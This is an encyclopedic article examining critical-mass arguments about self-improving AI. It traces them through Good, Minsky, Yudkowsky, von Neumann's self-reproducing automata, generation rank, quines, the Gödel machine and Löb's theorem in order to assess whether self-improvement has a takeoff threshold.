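# Critical-Mass Arguments About Self-Improving AI

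## What critical-mass arguments about self-improving AI claim

According to critical-mass arguments about self-improving AI, a program's efforts to improve itself die out below some level of ability and compound above it. The name comes from nuclear physics, where a chain reaction dies out in a small lump of uranium and grows in a large enough one. Alan Turing compared minds with atomic piles in 1950. Writers on AI risk often use the phrase loosely. *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), an introduction for newcomers, describes how progress might reach "a critical mass" at around the human level and then speed up in ways nobody could predict.

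If such an argument is sound, experience with systems below the critical level is a poor guide to systems above it, and very rapid growth could come right after years of small, fading gains. Otherwise, people can probably learn a good deal about later systems by watching earlier ones.

### Recursive self-improvement, seed AI and takeoff

Recursive self-improvement happens when an AI improves AI, including the ability to make further improvements. Many programs change or speed up their own code without doing this. Some computer viruses, for example, rewrite themselves only to hide from detection software. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2015) also excludes a system that buys more memory of the kind it already has, because it runs better but is no better at finding improvements. A system that engineered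 a faster type of memory would qualify.

Authors differ over how successful a process must be to count as recursive self-improvement. Yampolskiy reserves the term for systems that get better at getting better, and adds that in theory such systems escape diminishing returns, the tendency of each further improvement to take more effort than the last. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study of the subject, uses the term for everything from people doing almost all of the work to AI doing all of it. The AI may edit its own files or build a new system, and the gains may explode or fizzle. The broad sense is the useful one for testing a critical-mass argument, because the narrow sense excludes by definition any process that fizzles, which leaves nothing to test.

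A seed AI is a program built to improve itself, from a modest start, until it far exceeds its first design. The term is Eliezer Yudkowsky's. His half-finished draft *Coding A Transhuman AI* (1998), which he announced by email, had the alternative title "The Art of Seed AIs". In *Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a published*, which announced a later version, he described a seed AI as one "that can understand and rewrite its own source code". In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) thought that the right set of parts, even in primitive form, might work together as "a complete but imbecilic mind", which could serve as a framework for building the rest.

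Takeoff is the period in which AI ability rises rapidly because AI is improving AI. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) contrasted a slow takeoff, which takes months or years to pass the human level, with a hard takeoff, which reaches superintelligence in weeks or hours. A critical-mass argument is about when takeoff starts, so one can accept it and still expect slow growth.

### The argument, premise by premise

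Few authors write the argument out in full. Assembled from the versions below, it goes like this:

1. Below some level of ability, the changes that a program makes to itself soon run out or do it harm.
2. Above that level, each gain makes the next gain easier to get.
3. The level is one of general ability, as opposed to skill at some particular task.
4. So takeoff begins when an AI crosses that level of general ability.

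Yampolskiy uses a compiler to illustrate how changes run out. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions and can make them run faster. Programmers can apply an optimising compiler to its own source code. The first pass might make it 20 percent more efficient, the second 3 percent, and after a few more passes there is nothing left to gain. The compiler now runs faster, but it can only make the same optimisations as before.

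Self-improvement can also fail because a program makes itself worse. Yampolskiy points out that in general-purpose software, a gain in one area may bring a loss in another, so it is hard to establish that a new version is an improvement. A program that cannot distinguish helpful changes from harmful ones will keep some of the harmful ones.

There is a good deal of historical evidence for the first premise. In *Self-improving AI*, John Storrs Hall (2007) reviewed half a century of attempts to build learning programs that would keep improving themselves, and found that they stalled. Many researchers had come to call the hope of building such programs the "bootstrap fallacy". But this record supports a critical-mass argument less than it appears to, because systems below the threshold would also stall if there were no threshold and every system always stalled. Only a system above the supposed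 threshold could distinguish the two views, and Hall had no artificial example.

The second premise is the most likely to be wrong. "Easier" has to mean easier on balance, even though the obvious improvements are made first. A cleverer program facing harder problems may progress more slowly than its predecessor did. The premise must also hold for many rounds, since growth that levelled off after a couple of rounds would be a much smaller event than the one these arguments describe.

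The third premise is logically independent of the others. Someone could believe that improvement compounds above a certain level of skill, but think that skill at programming or running machine-learning experiments is enough, without broad competence. On that view, a fairly narrow system could start a takeoff, and testing general ability would be the wrong way to look for warning signs.

### Early statements

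The best-known early version is by the statistician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

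Good's inference depends on the word "all". He stipulated that the machine was superior at every intellectual activity and counted machine design among those activities, so he could conclude that it was superior at designing machines. Nothing would follow about its design skill if it were known only to beat every human at chess or at proving theorems. Without generality, the machine's skill at design would be a further assumption that required its own defense.

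Still, Good gives a sufficient condition. A machine that was excellent at designing machines but hopeless at everything else would set off the same sequence, if such a machine can exist. That depends on how much else a designer has to understand, which Good's definition does not settle. Yudkowsky later argued that intelligence is a system of interdependent parts, which would make such a lopsided machine unlikely. Good's argument also has nothing like the first premise, so it allows that a machine far short of his standard might already be improving itself at a growing rate.

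Another gap after the first step is that the argument does not establish how much better each new machine would be. If the improvements shrank with each generation, the series could level off even though each machine was better than the last. Yampolskiy reports that the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing assumption as a "proportionality thesis", on which increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design the next generation of AIs. This is close to the second premise, which Good's version also needs.

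Over the years, Good set the threshold for self-improvement at different points. In *Review of D. R. Hartree, Calculating Instruments and Machines*, Good (1951) guessed that machines would pass from intellectual inferiority to superiority when a machine "could do its own programming". In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to put to work on designing a better one. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) gives the most concrete version. The first machine would have about the potential intelligence of a small lizard. A machine to match a baby would cost many times as much, and one to match a baby Newton would cost a little more. That machine would be educated, shown how it was made, and set to design a successor that was larger and "far more economical". Good thought science would then develop far faster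 than ever before.

He also considered whether machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and judged it "odds on" that it does not. He guessed that the machine would be built in 1978. By 1965 he thought it "more probable than not" that it would be built within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but that is not evidence about what would happen once someone had built the machine.

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, came nearer to the full argument in September 1966. Scientific American's *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* reprints the passage. Minsky wrote that a program would need at least a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems, and some ability to recognise an improvement, before it could improve itself substantially. The programs of his day were "not quite smart enough" and could improve only programs much simpler than themselves.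 He expected "a rapid evolutionary process" to start as soon as people wrote programs that could really improve themselves. In a further passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Minsky described the machine improving both itself and its model of itself. He could not easily tell how near the "threshold" was, a word later authors kept, but he wrote that beyond it "the world will not be the same".

Unlike Good, Minsky described both a stalled regime below the threshold and a runaway one above it. The stalled regime resembles the one John von Neumann described for machines that build machines, where construction degenerates below a critical size and can become explosive above it. Minsky also required less generality than Good did. He required a program to understand itself and judge improvements, but did not say that it must first match people in every area.

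In 2001, Yudkowsky, who named seed AI, listed separate assumptions for forecasting AI and for designing it safely. A cautious forecaster should assume that self-enhancement needs "near human-equivalent intelligence" before it can reach the "takeoff point". A cautious designer of safe AI should assume that self-modifying systems can begin an open-ended build-up of complexity "without general intelligence". The lists differ for the same reason that planners of a toll bridge assume half the expected traffic when they forecast revenue, but ten times the expected traffic, in fifteen-ton trucks, when they decide how strong to make it. Yudkowsky thought an extremely rapid takeoff was the most likely outcome, but he held that safety engineers should not rely on self-improvement requiring general intelligence.

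The phrase "general ability" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to the range of things a machine can do or to how well it does them. Good's ultraintelligent machine does everything better than anyone. Yudkowsky's complete but imbecilic mind has the range but very little skill, yet he expected its intelligence, however primitive, to become a tool for building more. Someone who says that takeoff requires general intelligence may mean either kind of machine, and the two could be built decades apart.

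### What writers mean by "the threshold"

A different ambiguity, in the term "the threshold", causes more trouble because it affects what would count as evidence. Some writers use the term for a property that a machine either has or lacks, others for a number that rises past 1, and others for a share of the work that AI has taken over.

Self-understanding, in Minsky's argument, and the ability to program oneself, in Good's 1951 review, are both properties of this sort. Hall states the idea most carefully. In the theory of computation, a machine with a few basic features is universal, meaning it can compute whatever any other computer can, given enough time and memory. A faster processor doesn't let it compute anything more. Hall asks whether learning has a similar cut-off, "a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit". He distinguishes this from the ability to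 build one's equal. Humans might build a mind as good as a human one, and that mind might do the same, without any of them being able to build a better one.

Hall concludes that such a level does exist, but that the average person may fall just short of it. His clearest example of something above that level is the scientific community, whose members can correct one another when one of them gets stuck. If he is right, no single machine ever needs to be above it. He infers that AIs would have to be as capable as research scientists, and form a community, before feedback could run without limit, so any takeoff would be slower than people had imagined. The inference from human science is suggestive at best, because a few centuries of continued progress don't show that science can advance without limit.

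The numerical sense is easiest to explain with the multiplication factor, which is the average number of further improvements of similar size that one improvement leads to in the next round. With a factor of 0.5, 100 improvements lead to 50, then 25, and the process dies out. With a factor of 1.5, they lead to 150, then 225, and the process grows. A process that dies out is called subcritical, and one that grows is called supercritical.

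Economists tend to use another number. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* sets out their standard equation,

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r,$$

where $A$ is the capability of AI, $k$ is a constant, and the exponent $r$ expresses how strongly present capability feeds into further progress. When $r$ equals 1, growth is exponential and each doubling takes as long as the last. Above 1, each doubling is quicker than the one before, and on paper capability becomes infinite at a finite date, though the study's author doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. Below 1, each doubling takes longer. The critical value is 1 here too, but the quantity is not the same. A multiplication factor of 0.5 means that total improvement comes to a stop, whereas with $r$ at 0.5 capability goes on rising forever, only more slowly than an exponential.

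The automation share is the fraction of the tasks in a line of work that AI does without people. Some authors put the important threshold at 100 percent. Yampolskiy, for instance, distinguishes direct recursive self-improvement, in which the system makes all the modifications, from indirect self-improvement, in which human scientists take part. When a company reports how much of its code AI writes, that share covers only one task among many.

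The self-applied compiler shows that a system can be fully automated and reprogram itself while its gains shrink. Suppose a script repeatedly runs the compiler over its own source code, checks that each new version still works, and keeps it if it is faster. The automation share is 100 percent, because nobody intervenes after the start. The system also has the property Good named in 1951, at least in a weak sense, since it does its own reprogramming. Yet the first pass gained 20 percent and the second gained 3, a ratio of 0.15. If the ratio stayed there, the compiler would never get more than about 24 percent faster than it was at the start.

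In a hypothetical laboratory, AI tools do half the work and people do the rest. None of the tools can rewrite itself unaided, but every gain in the tools lets the laboratory find a gain 1.2 times as large in the next round. The laboratory lacks the property and is only half automated, yet its improvements compound. Whether a real laboratory could sustain this is an open question, but the case is coherent, so compounding does not by definition require full automation.

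A critical-mass argument therefore combines two thresholds that could in principle be far apart. One is a multiplication factor of 1, below which improvement dies out and above which it compounds. The other is a level of general ability. Anyone who makes the argument is betting that AI reaches both at about the same time. An automation share is not enough to show whether they are right, because the compiler has a share of 100 percent and still stalls within a few passes.

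## Von Neumann's threshold for machines that build machines

In *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1966) pointed out that two familiar facts about building things seem to contradict each other. A machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. In general, a machine that builds another seems to need a complete plan of it, plus rules for carrying out the plan, so the builder would have to be more complicated than its product. If each machine built the next, they would become simpler with every generation. But living things have offspring as complicated as themselves, and over many generations some have had far more complicated descendants.

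Von Neumann told an audience at the University of Illinois in December 1949 that there is a "critical size below which the process of synthesis is degenerative". Machines below this size can build only machines simpler than themselves. Above it, with the right arrangement, synthesis can become "explosive", with each machine building others that are more complex than itself and can do more. Some writers on self-improving AI trace their own arguments to this passage.

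The exact wording of the published lectures is not a very reliable record of what von Neumann said. They came out nine years after his death, and their editor, Arthur Burks, worked mainly from a typescript with gaps and unintelligible passages. The recording no longer existed, and von Neumann had never corrected the typescript. Burks also had von Neumann's outline and two sets of notes taken at the lectures. He kept the original phrasing where he could but often had to use his own words.

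### What von Neumann meant by complication

Von Neumann used the word "complication", for want of a better name, for the quantity that shrinks or grows from one machine to the next. He described it as "the potentiality to do things", meaning how involved a machine's purposeful operations are, not how intricate the machine is. A shredded car has more pieces than a working one and would take longer to describe, but it has almost no complication in this sense.

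Von Neumann never measured complication and admitted that he did not know how. He expected a proper definition to come from studying examples, and pointed out that physicists had studied simple mechanical and thermal systems for a long time before they arrived at the concepts of energy and entropy. In the meantime he counted parts, which he called the crudest possible standard. He guessed that, with one or two dozen kinds of simple part, the critical number of parts would be in the millions.

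The shredded car shows that having many parts is not enough. The critical number also depends on what counts as a part. Von Neumann warned that treating whole organisms as the parts would assume what needed explaining. If a single part could copy itself, the critical number would be one. Using atoms as the parts would mean working through too much chemistry.

In lectures to a small group of friends in June 1948, von Neumann listed eight kinds of part for a machine that builds machines. Four handled signals. The other four were a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts when stimulated, an organ that welds parts together and an organ that cuts them apart. The builder would float among an unlimited supply of these parts and would catch and identify the ones that bumped into it.

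### A constructor, a copier and a controller

The main idea came from Alan Turing's work in the 1930s on universal computers. Once a computer is complex enough to be universal, any additional complexity can go into its instructions without changing the machine. Von Neumann set out to apply the same idea to machines that build other machines.

In his design, every machine $X$ has a description, written $\phi(X)$, which is a stored plan that other machines can both copy and carry out. He pictured it as a chain of girders, with a side piece for each 1 and no side piece for each 0. Three machines work on descriptions:

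- The constructor, $A$, reads a description and builds the machine it describes out of the loose parts nearby. It uses up the description as it goes.
- The copier, $B$, turns one description into two, whatever the description is of.
- The controller, $C$, has $B$ copy the description and then has $A$ build $X$ from one of the copies. It ties the other copy to the new machine and cuts the pair loose.

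So far, this is all consistent with the rule that builders are more complicated than their products. The constructor can build $X$ only if it has a description of $X$, and von Neumann accepted that this description is as complicated as $X$. Copying the description takes an extra machine, and two copies are no more advanced than one.

The last step is to let $X$ be the three machines together. The combination $A+B+C$, with its own description attached, then produces another $A+B+C$ with the same description attached:

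$$(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C)\;\longrightarrow\;(A+B+C)+\phi(A+B+C).$$

None of the three can reproduce by itself, but together they can.

The description only has to cover $A$, $B$ and $C$, not itself, because the machine uses it in two ways. The constructor carries it out, and the copier duplicates it without carrying it out. The machine therefore does not need a plan that includes a plan of the plan, and so on forever. (Programmers use the same trick to write quines, programs that print their own source code, and Kleene's recursion theorem generalises it.) Von Neumann also did not have to assume self-reproduction, because he specified what each machine does with any $X$ before he chose this particular one.

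The copier has a fixed size but can copy a description of any length, so a parent can pass on a plan for something much larger than the copier. This also defeats the argument from machine tools, which assumed that a builder must exceed whatever it builds.

In a later manuscript, which Burks published in the same volume, von Neumann explained why the machine uses a description instead of copying itself directly. A direct copier would have to probe each part of the original and observe its reaction, and probing a working machine might set off other parts and change the machine during the copying. A description does not react this way. He also suspected that a general method for copying machines without descriptions would run into logical paradoxes.

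### Which changes the offspring inherit

Suppose someone adds the plan of another machine, $D$, to the description, where $D$ can be any machine. An $A+B+C$ that carries $\phi(A+B+C+D)$ will build an $A+B+C+D$ and give it a copy of that description. The offspring has a working part that its parent lacked, so it can do something its parent could not. The argument from machine tools implies that this should never happen.

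The gain is smaller than it looks, because the parent already carried the description of $D$. If a description is as complicated as the thing it describes, the parent and description together were already about as complicated as the offspring's working parts. From then on, each generation is the same as the last, so complexity keeps rising only if something keeps changing the description.

Von Neumann considered random changes to a single element, which he compared to mutations. The effect depends on where the change falls.

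| Where the change falls | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| The working $A$, $B$ or $C$ | The machine fails to reproduce itself completely |
| The working $D$ | This machine's $D$ behaves differently, but its offspring get the original $D$ |
| The description of $A$, $B$ or $C$ | The machine has offspring, but they are sterile |
| The description of $D$ | The offspring have a modified $D$ and pass it on |

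Only a change to the description of $D$ normally lasts. A family of these machines can therefore vary in everything except the machinery of reproduction, which has to stay nearly constant. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought this was why evolution can go on indefinitely. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early self-reproducing machines, quotes him as saying that evolution only has to "modify and extend the genetic instructions" as organisms become more complex, without redesigning the basic machinery.

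Readers disagree somewhat about what the threshold marks. Many think von Neumann was asking how a machine could copy itself. Rocha (2025), in *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, argues that von Neumann wanted to find the minimum complexity for evolution by natural selection, and that he regarded mere copying as trivial. Von Neumann did remark that growing crystals reproduce themselves on any naive definition, and he proposed to exclude them by requiring that a self-reproducing system can also pass on mutations. *From Idea to Reality* likewise presents reproduction as his means of getting machines complex enough to solve real scientific and engineering problems.

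Rocha's reading fits von Neumann's aims, although the sentence about a critical size concerns only construction, not selection. Crystals are very simple and still produce their equals, so on either reading "below the critical size, everything degenerates" is false unless one excludes crystals by definition.

### What the design establishes

The design shows that a machine can build another as complex as itself, and can also build one with abilities that it lacks. Von Neumann was working on a fully detailed version when he put the project aside in about 1953. This version replaces the floating parts with an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states. Burks completed the design after von Neumann's death. A single machine with its description takes up roughly 200,000 cells, according to *From Idea to Reality*, and the first computer implementation, somewhat simplified, appeared only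 in 1995.

The other half of the claim, that everything below some size degenerates, has much less support. A working design proves that the critical size is no larger than that design, but proving that it is no smaller would require showing that every smaller machine fails. Von Neumann did not attempt this, and he wrote that he could not show that his constructions were optimal or his assumptions minimal. Rocha notes that researchers have since found simpler implementations.

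### Whether the descendants improve

Nothing in von Neumann's design makes later machines better than earlier ones. The constructor is universal in the sense that it can build anything described to it, but it does not design anything, and the copier copies good and bad descriptions alike.

In his later manuscript, von Neumann listed five questions about automata, and he expected to answer the ones about construction and self-reproduction. The last question was whether automata could progress from simpler to more complicated types, and from less to more efficient ones. He thought this question first needed a clearer formulation, including a definition of "efficiency".

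Von Neumann suggested two ways such machines might improve. The first was natural selection. Machines that reproduce on a grid will eventually run into each other, and he thought the resulting conflicts might drive evolution, under conditions that could be quite complicated. The second is closer to self-improvement. He saw no difficulty in giving a machine a device that rewrites parts of the machine's description in response to its experience, so that its offspring inherit the effects. But he did not say how the device would find useful changes, and he thought the idea needed much more analysis.

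Some early experiments suggest that reproduction and inherited variation are not enough to produce growing complexity. In the early 1950s Nils Aall Barricelli studied whole numbers that copied themselves along a strip of squares, at first by hand and later on the computer that von Neumann's group had built in Princeton. In the simplest version, when two numbers tried to copy themselves into the same square, a different number appeared there, a mutation that later copies could inherit. *From Idea to Reality* recounts that this system could settle into a stable state, and that Barricelli complained that the numbers would "never become anything more complex than plain numbers".

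He then changed the rules so that a number could reproduce only with the help of another number nearby. Cooperating groups formed, and one dominant kind succeeded another over thousands of generations. In 1959 and 1960 he made rival groups play a simple game for each contested space. In several runs, the share of groups that played with any skill rose. Other runs gave different results, and in at least one a parasite evolved and disrupted its hosts' progress.

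Barricelli's numbers could copy themselves from the start, so his experiments are relevant to what happens above von Neumann's threshold but do not test the threshold itself. Whether complexity grew depended on the rules of their world and on what the numbers had to compete for.

### How fast the machines multiply

In von Neumann's sentence, "explosive" refers to machines building more complex machines, whether quickly or slowly, though the word suggests speed. How quickly the machines multiply depends on details he could have specified differently.

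Whether the machines multiply depends on how many copies of the description the copier makes. In the lecture it makes two. The constructor uses up one and the offspring gets the other, so the parent can no longer reproduce and there is only ever one fertile machine. Burks pointed out that with three copies the parent could keep one. The number of fertile machines would then double each round for as long as the supply of parts held out. The second design is almost identical to the first and hardly more complicated.

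On the grid, this sort of doubling could not continue for long. A cell can affect only its four immediate neighbours, and only after a delay of at least one time step. After $t$ steps, an event in one cell can therefore have affected at most

$$2t^2+2t+1$$

cells. A machine that starts with a fixed size can spread no faster than this in the long run, and each of its descendants takes up room. So the population can grow at most in proportion to the square of the time: ten times as long allows about a hundred times as many machines. Steady doubling would soon overtake that limit. These machines are above the threshold, since they can build their equals without end, and yet their numbers cannot grow exponentially for long.

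The design also leaves out much that would slow down a physical machine. Von Neumann set aside fuel and energy in his first version, and *From Idea to Reality* adds that his machines cannot maintain themselves and would be very vulnerable to damage.

### Generation rank

Almost sixty years after the lectures, a group of engineers tried to make the threshold exact. *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a 2008 conference paper, introduced a quantity called generation rank. Menezes and Kabamba (2008) give the clearest definitions in *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems*, a University of Michigan report on how to found a robot colony in space with as little cargo as possible. They complained that von Neumann had not defined complexity or degeneracy and had never computed the threshold.

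Generation rank measures how long a line of machines a given machine can start. Let $M_0$ be the set of all the machines under consideration, and define further sets one after another:

$$M_{i+1}=\{x \in M_0 : x \text{ can build some machine in } M_i\}.$$

$M_1$ contains the machines that can build a machine, $M_2$ contains the machines that can build a machine that can build a machine, and so on. A machine has rank $i$ if it belongs to $M_i$ but not to $M_{i+1}$. A machine that belongs to every set has full rank.

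For example, a workshop might have four machines. A press stamps spoons, which are not machines, so it has rank 0. A lathe can make presses but no other machine, so it has rank 1. A robot can make lathes but no other machine, so it has rank 2. The fourth machine, a replicator, can make a copy of itself, so it belongs to every set. $M_3$ and all later sets contain only the replicator. The threshold is the number at which the sets stop shrinking, which is 3 here.

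Below the threshold, rank always falls from parent to offspring. Suppose a machine of rank 2 could build another machine of rank 2. Then it could build a member of $M_2$, which would put it in $M_3$, so its rank would not be 2. The same reasoning works for any rank below the threshold. A machine at the threshold can avoid the decline because it can build at least one machine that also has full rank.

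This gives "degenerative" a precise meaning, but the threshold it produces depends on the whole collection of machines and is not a fixed amount of complexity that a machine must have. If someone removes the robot from the workshop, the sets stop shrinking one step earlier and the threshold drops from 3 to 2, although the replicator has not changed.

Generation rank also has no counterpart to von Neumann's explosive regime. By definition, any machine that can build a machine of full rank has full rank itself, and any other parent outranks its offspring. Offspring therefore never outrank their parents. A simple replicator that endlessly makes identical copies of itself has the same rank as a machine whose descendants become more capable in every generation. Rank measures whether a line of machines can continue, which is only part of the potentiality to do things.

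The 2008 conference paper also derived two thresholds from the one for rank. The first is the least information that can specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate. The second is the length of the shortest description of such a machine in a given language. Both are closer to von Neumann's count of parts and have a similar weakness, since changing the language can change the length.

In a later journal version, *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011) applied the theory to a simulated robot arm that assembles another arm by picking up its components and putting them in place. An arm counted as having reproduced if every component ended up within an allowed tolerance. Small errors in one arm led to larger errors in the arm it built, and after some generations reproduction failed. When the arms could sense and correct their errors, the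 decline stopped. The computed thresholds agreed with the simulations in both cases. To cross the threshold, these arms needed to place components accurately but did not need a broader range of abilities.

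## How rewriting code differs from constructing offspring

Most of von Neumann's design deals with building a machine from loose parts. A computer program doesn't have to do this work. One command copies a file of any length, and a program runs as soon as the computer loads its file, so the description is already the program.

Something else still has to do the construction and copying, though. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) point out in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* that a file, like a sheet of paper, cannot copy itself. The operating system copies the file, as a photocopier copies the paper. In von Neumann's terms, the computer supplies the constructor and the copier, and engineers built both before the program existed. A program is roughly like a virus, which contains instructions but relies on a cell to execute them.

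So any AI that runs on a computer is past the construction threshold before it starts. What von Neumann solved comes free with the hardware, and what he left open, where better descriptions come from, is nearly the whole difficulty. If self-improving programs have a threshold of their own, it probably has to do with finding useful changes or recognising them. (Construction would matter again for an AI that needed new chips, because then somebody has to run a factory.)

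### Getting at one's own text

Another candidate for a threshold is self-access. A program that cannot read its own code will have trouble improving it, and one might think that only a large and sophisticated program could contain a complete account of itself. In fact 31 characters of the programming language Python are enough:

```
s='s=%r;print(s%%s)';print(s%s)
```

This is a quine, a program that prints its own source code. The text between the quotation marks is a template, which Python stores under the name `s`. The last instruction fills in the template with the template itself and prints the result. Python replaces `%r` with the whole template, including the quotation marks, and turns the doubled percent sign into a single one, so the output is the same 31 characters. The program uses the template both as a pattern to follow and as text to copy, just as von Neumann's machine both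 carries out its description and duplicates it.

The logician Stephen Kleene proved a much more general result in 1938. Let $f$ be any procedure that takes the text of a program and always returns the text of a program. By Kleene's recursion theorem, there is a program $e$ that behaves exactly as $f(e)$ does. If $f(x)$ is the program "print $x$", then $e$ is a quine. If $f(x)$ is "count the characters in $x$", then $e$ reports its own length. If $f(x)$ is "run $x$ for at most a million steps and report what happens", then $e$ simulates itself.

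To prove this, let $g(x)$ be a program that runs $x$ with the text of $x$ as input, and then runs the program that $x$ outputs. Let $v$ be a program that computes $f(g(x))$ from $x$, and let $e=g(v)$. By the definition of $g$, $e$ runs $v$ on the text of $v$, which produces $f(g(v))$. Since $g(v)$ is $e$, this output is $f(e)$, which $e$ then runs.

Yampolskiy raises the worry that a system would need all of its memory to model itself, which would leave no room to record the result and would lead to an infinite regress of self-models. Quines, which are programs that print their own source code, show that a program can reproduce its own text without this problem. Some of the worry still applies to a program's behaviour. A program with spare memory can simulate itself, but the simulation is generally slower than the original, so the program cannot use it to predict what it will do.

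Self-access therefore does not set a high threshold. Self-understanding is harder, and Yampolskiy gives the example of a squirrel, which cannot work out how a squirrel's brain operates. A language model could read a file of its own weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, and still be unable to identify which ones to change. Zhang and colleagues therefore set their proposed threshold higher, at a system's ability to simulate and evaluate its own operation.

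### Editing, writing and training

"Self-improvement" covers at least three processes. A program can edit itself while it runs. It can write a separate program as its successor. Or it can train a successor network, by choosing a design and some data and letting an optimisation procedure find the weights.

| | Von Neumann's machine | Editing a running program | Writing a successor program | Training a successor network |
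|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | A stored description | The running code | A copy of the code | Training code and data |
| What it builds | A new machine, out of loose parts | The same program, altered | A new file, ready to run | New weights |
| What survives a failure | The parent, infertile unless it kept a description | Nothing, without a backup | The parent | The parent, less the cost of training |
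| Who or what judges | Nobody, or natural selection | The program, by proof or test | The parent, by proof or test | The parent or people, by tests after training |

Editing code in place is the least like von Neumann's construction. His machine's offspring inherit a change only if it is made to the description. In a program that edits itself, the working part and the description are the same text, so a change takes effect at once and lasts. *Gödel Agent*, by Yin, Wang and colleagues, describes a system that Zhang and colleagues count among those that modify their own source code as they run. The system has no predefined routine for improving itself.

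A program that rewrites itself can damage the part that does the editing, leaving no working parent to repair it. Even reading running code takes care. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the example of the instruction pointer, a number that records which instruction the computer has reached. The program changes this number by reading it. Von Neumann had a similar reason for having his machine copy a description instead of a working machine.

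Writing a successor is the closest of the three to his construction. The offspring comes from a description, a change to the description passes to later generations, and the parent survives. The main difference is that the parent edits the description on purpose. If the new program crashes, the parent deletes it and tries again. A program that saves a backup before each edit gets the same protection, as long as something outside the program can restore it.

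A successor can also do its ordinary tasks better than its parent but be worse at writing successors, which would make it the software equivalent of von Neumann's sterile offspring. Tests on ordinary tasks would not catch this failure. The parent would have to let the successor write its own successor and test that one too.

Training departs from von Neumann's construction in a different way, because nobody writes a description of the finished network. The training code and data specify how to produce it, but the parent cannot predict from them exactly what the trained network will do. This may be an advantage, since the network can have skills that no human or AI programmer could have written down. But if a successor takes months of computing to produce, a failed attempt wastes that time.

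Training can also degenerate through model collapse, in which networks that train on the output of earlier networks lose variety from one generation to the next. Zhang and colleagues review work showing that even a small share of machine-made data can trigger it. They argue that because the fault is in the data, it would affect even a system with a perfect model of itself. Model collapse looks a lot like von Neumann's degenerative synthesis, except that, according to the review, making the machine bigger does not prevent it.

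### A machine that waits for a proof

A self-improving program needs a way to decide which changes to keep, however it makes them. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design, uses the strictest standard. It rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement.

The machine starts with two programs that share its computer. One interacts with the outside world as well as its designers could manage. The other searches for proofs from axioms that describe the hardware, the machine's initial code, the costs and rewards of its actions, and whatever the designers know about the environment. (The code can include a full description of itself for the same reason that a quine can.) The machine also has a utility function $u$, usually its expected total reward over the rest of its lifetime.

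The search goes through pairs, each with a candidate rewrite and an attempted proof. The machine carries out a rewrite only when it has proved that

$$u(\text{rewrite now}) > u(\text{keep the present code and go on searching}).$$

The rewrite may replace any part of the software, including the proof searcher.

This test is demanding because the right-hand side, the utility of continuing to search, includes the chance of finding something better later. A proof of the inequality therefore establishes that switching now is better than waiting for any alternative the present searcher might find. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite "globally optimal", which slightly overstates the result. The rewrite is optimal relative to the machine's axioms, utility function and searcher, and it need not lead to the best program possible. But the test does account for sterile successors. A rewrite that damaged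 the machine's ability to make later rewrites would lower $u$, so the machine does not need a separate test for changes to that ability.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove, and that one can construct environments in which it can never prove any rewrite worthwhile.

Time is a more practical limit. The initial searcher divides its time among all possible proof-writing programs, and longer programs get much smaller shares. If their language had two instructions, a program of 100 instructions would get about one step in every $2^{100}$, or roughly $10^{30}$. In theory the search is still of optimal order, because this factor stays the same however hard the theorems get. Schmidhuber hopes the machine will find a proof that lets it switch to a faster searcher, but it has to find the first such proof with the slow one.

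The Gödel machine can in principle take on any problem its designers can formalise. It has complete access to its own code, and if its axioms are true it never accepts a bad change. Yet it might run for a billion years without rewriting any of that code. Schmidhuber's theorem is about the quality of the changes. It leaves open whether there will be many of them and whether each will make the next easier, both of which matter for critical-mass arguments.

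A rise in $u$ does not always mean a rise in ability. Schmidhuber considers an environment in which the machine gets the most reward by repeating one simple action forever, as fast as it can. In that environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher.

### Löb's theorem and trust in a successor

A program that requires proof runs into another difficulty when its successor will also act on proofs, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let $T$ be a consistent logical system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and let $P$ be any statement. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ can prove "if $T$ proves $P$, then $P$ is true", then $T$ can already prove $P$. So $T$ cannot be used to show in advance that its own proofs are reliable, except for proofs of statements that $T$ can already prove.

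Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, worked out what this means for self-modification. They studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve similar ones in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Suppose that a parent reasons in $T$, and that its proposed successor will take an action only after proving in $T$ that the action is safe. The parent would like to argue as follows:

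1. If the successor takes an action, $T$ proves that the action is safe.
2. If $T$ proves that an action is safe, then it is safe.
3. So every action that the successor takes is safe.

Löb's theorem rules out step 2, except for actions that $T$ can already prove safe. The parent could check each of those actions individually, but then it would have to foresee everything the successor might do, so there would be little point in building a cleverer successor.

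The parent can complete the argument if the successor uses a weaker logic. Set theory, for example, can prove that the theorems of ordinary arithmetic are true. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, an essay about the problem, describes this result as a limit on trust. An agent can trust only an agent with a "strictly weaker reasoning system" than its own, and that agent can trust only a still weaker one. A line of agents built this way loses logical strength with each generation, just as von Neumann's degenerating line of machines loses complexity.

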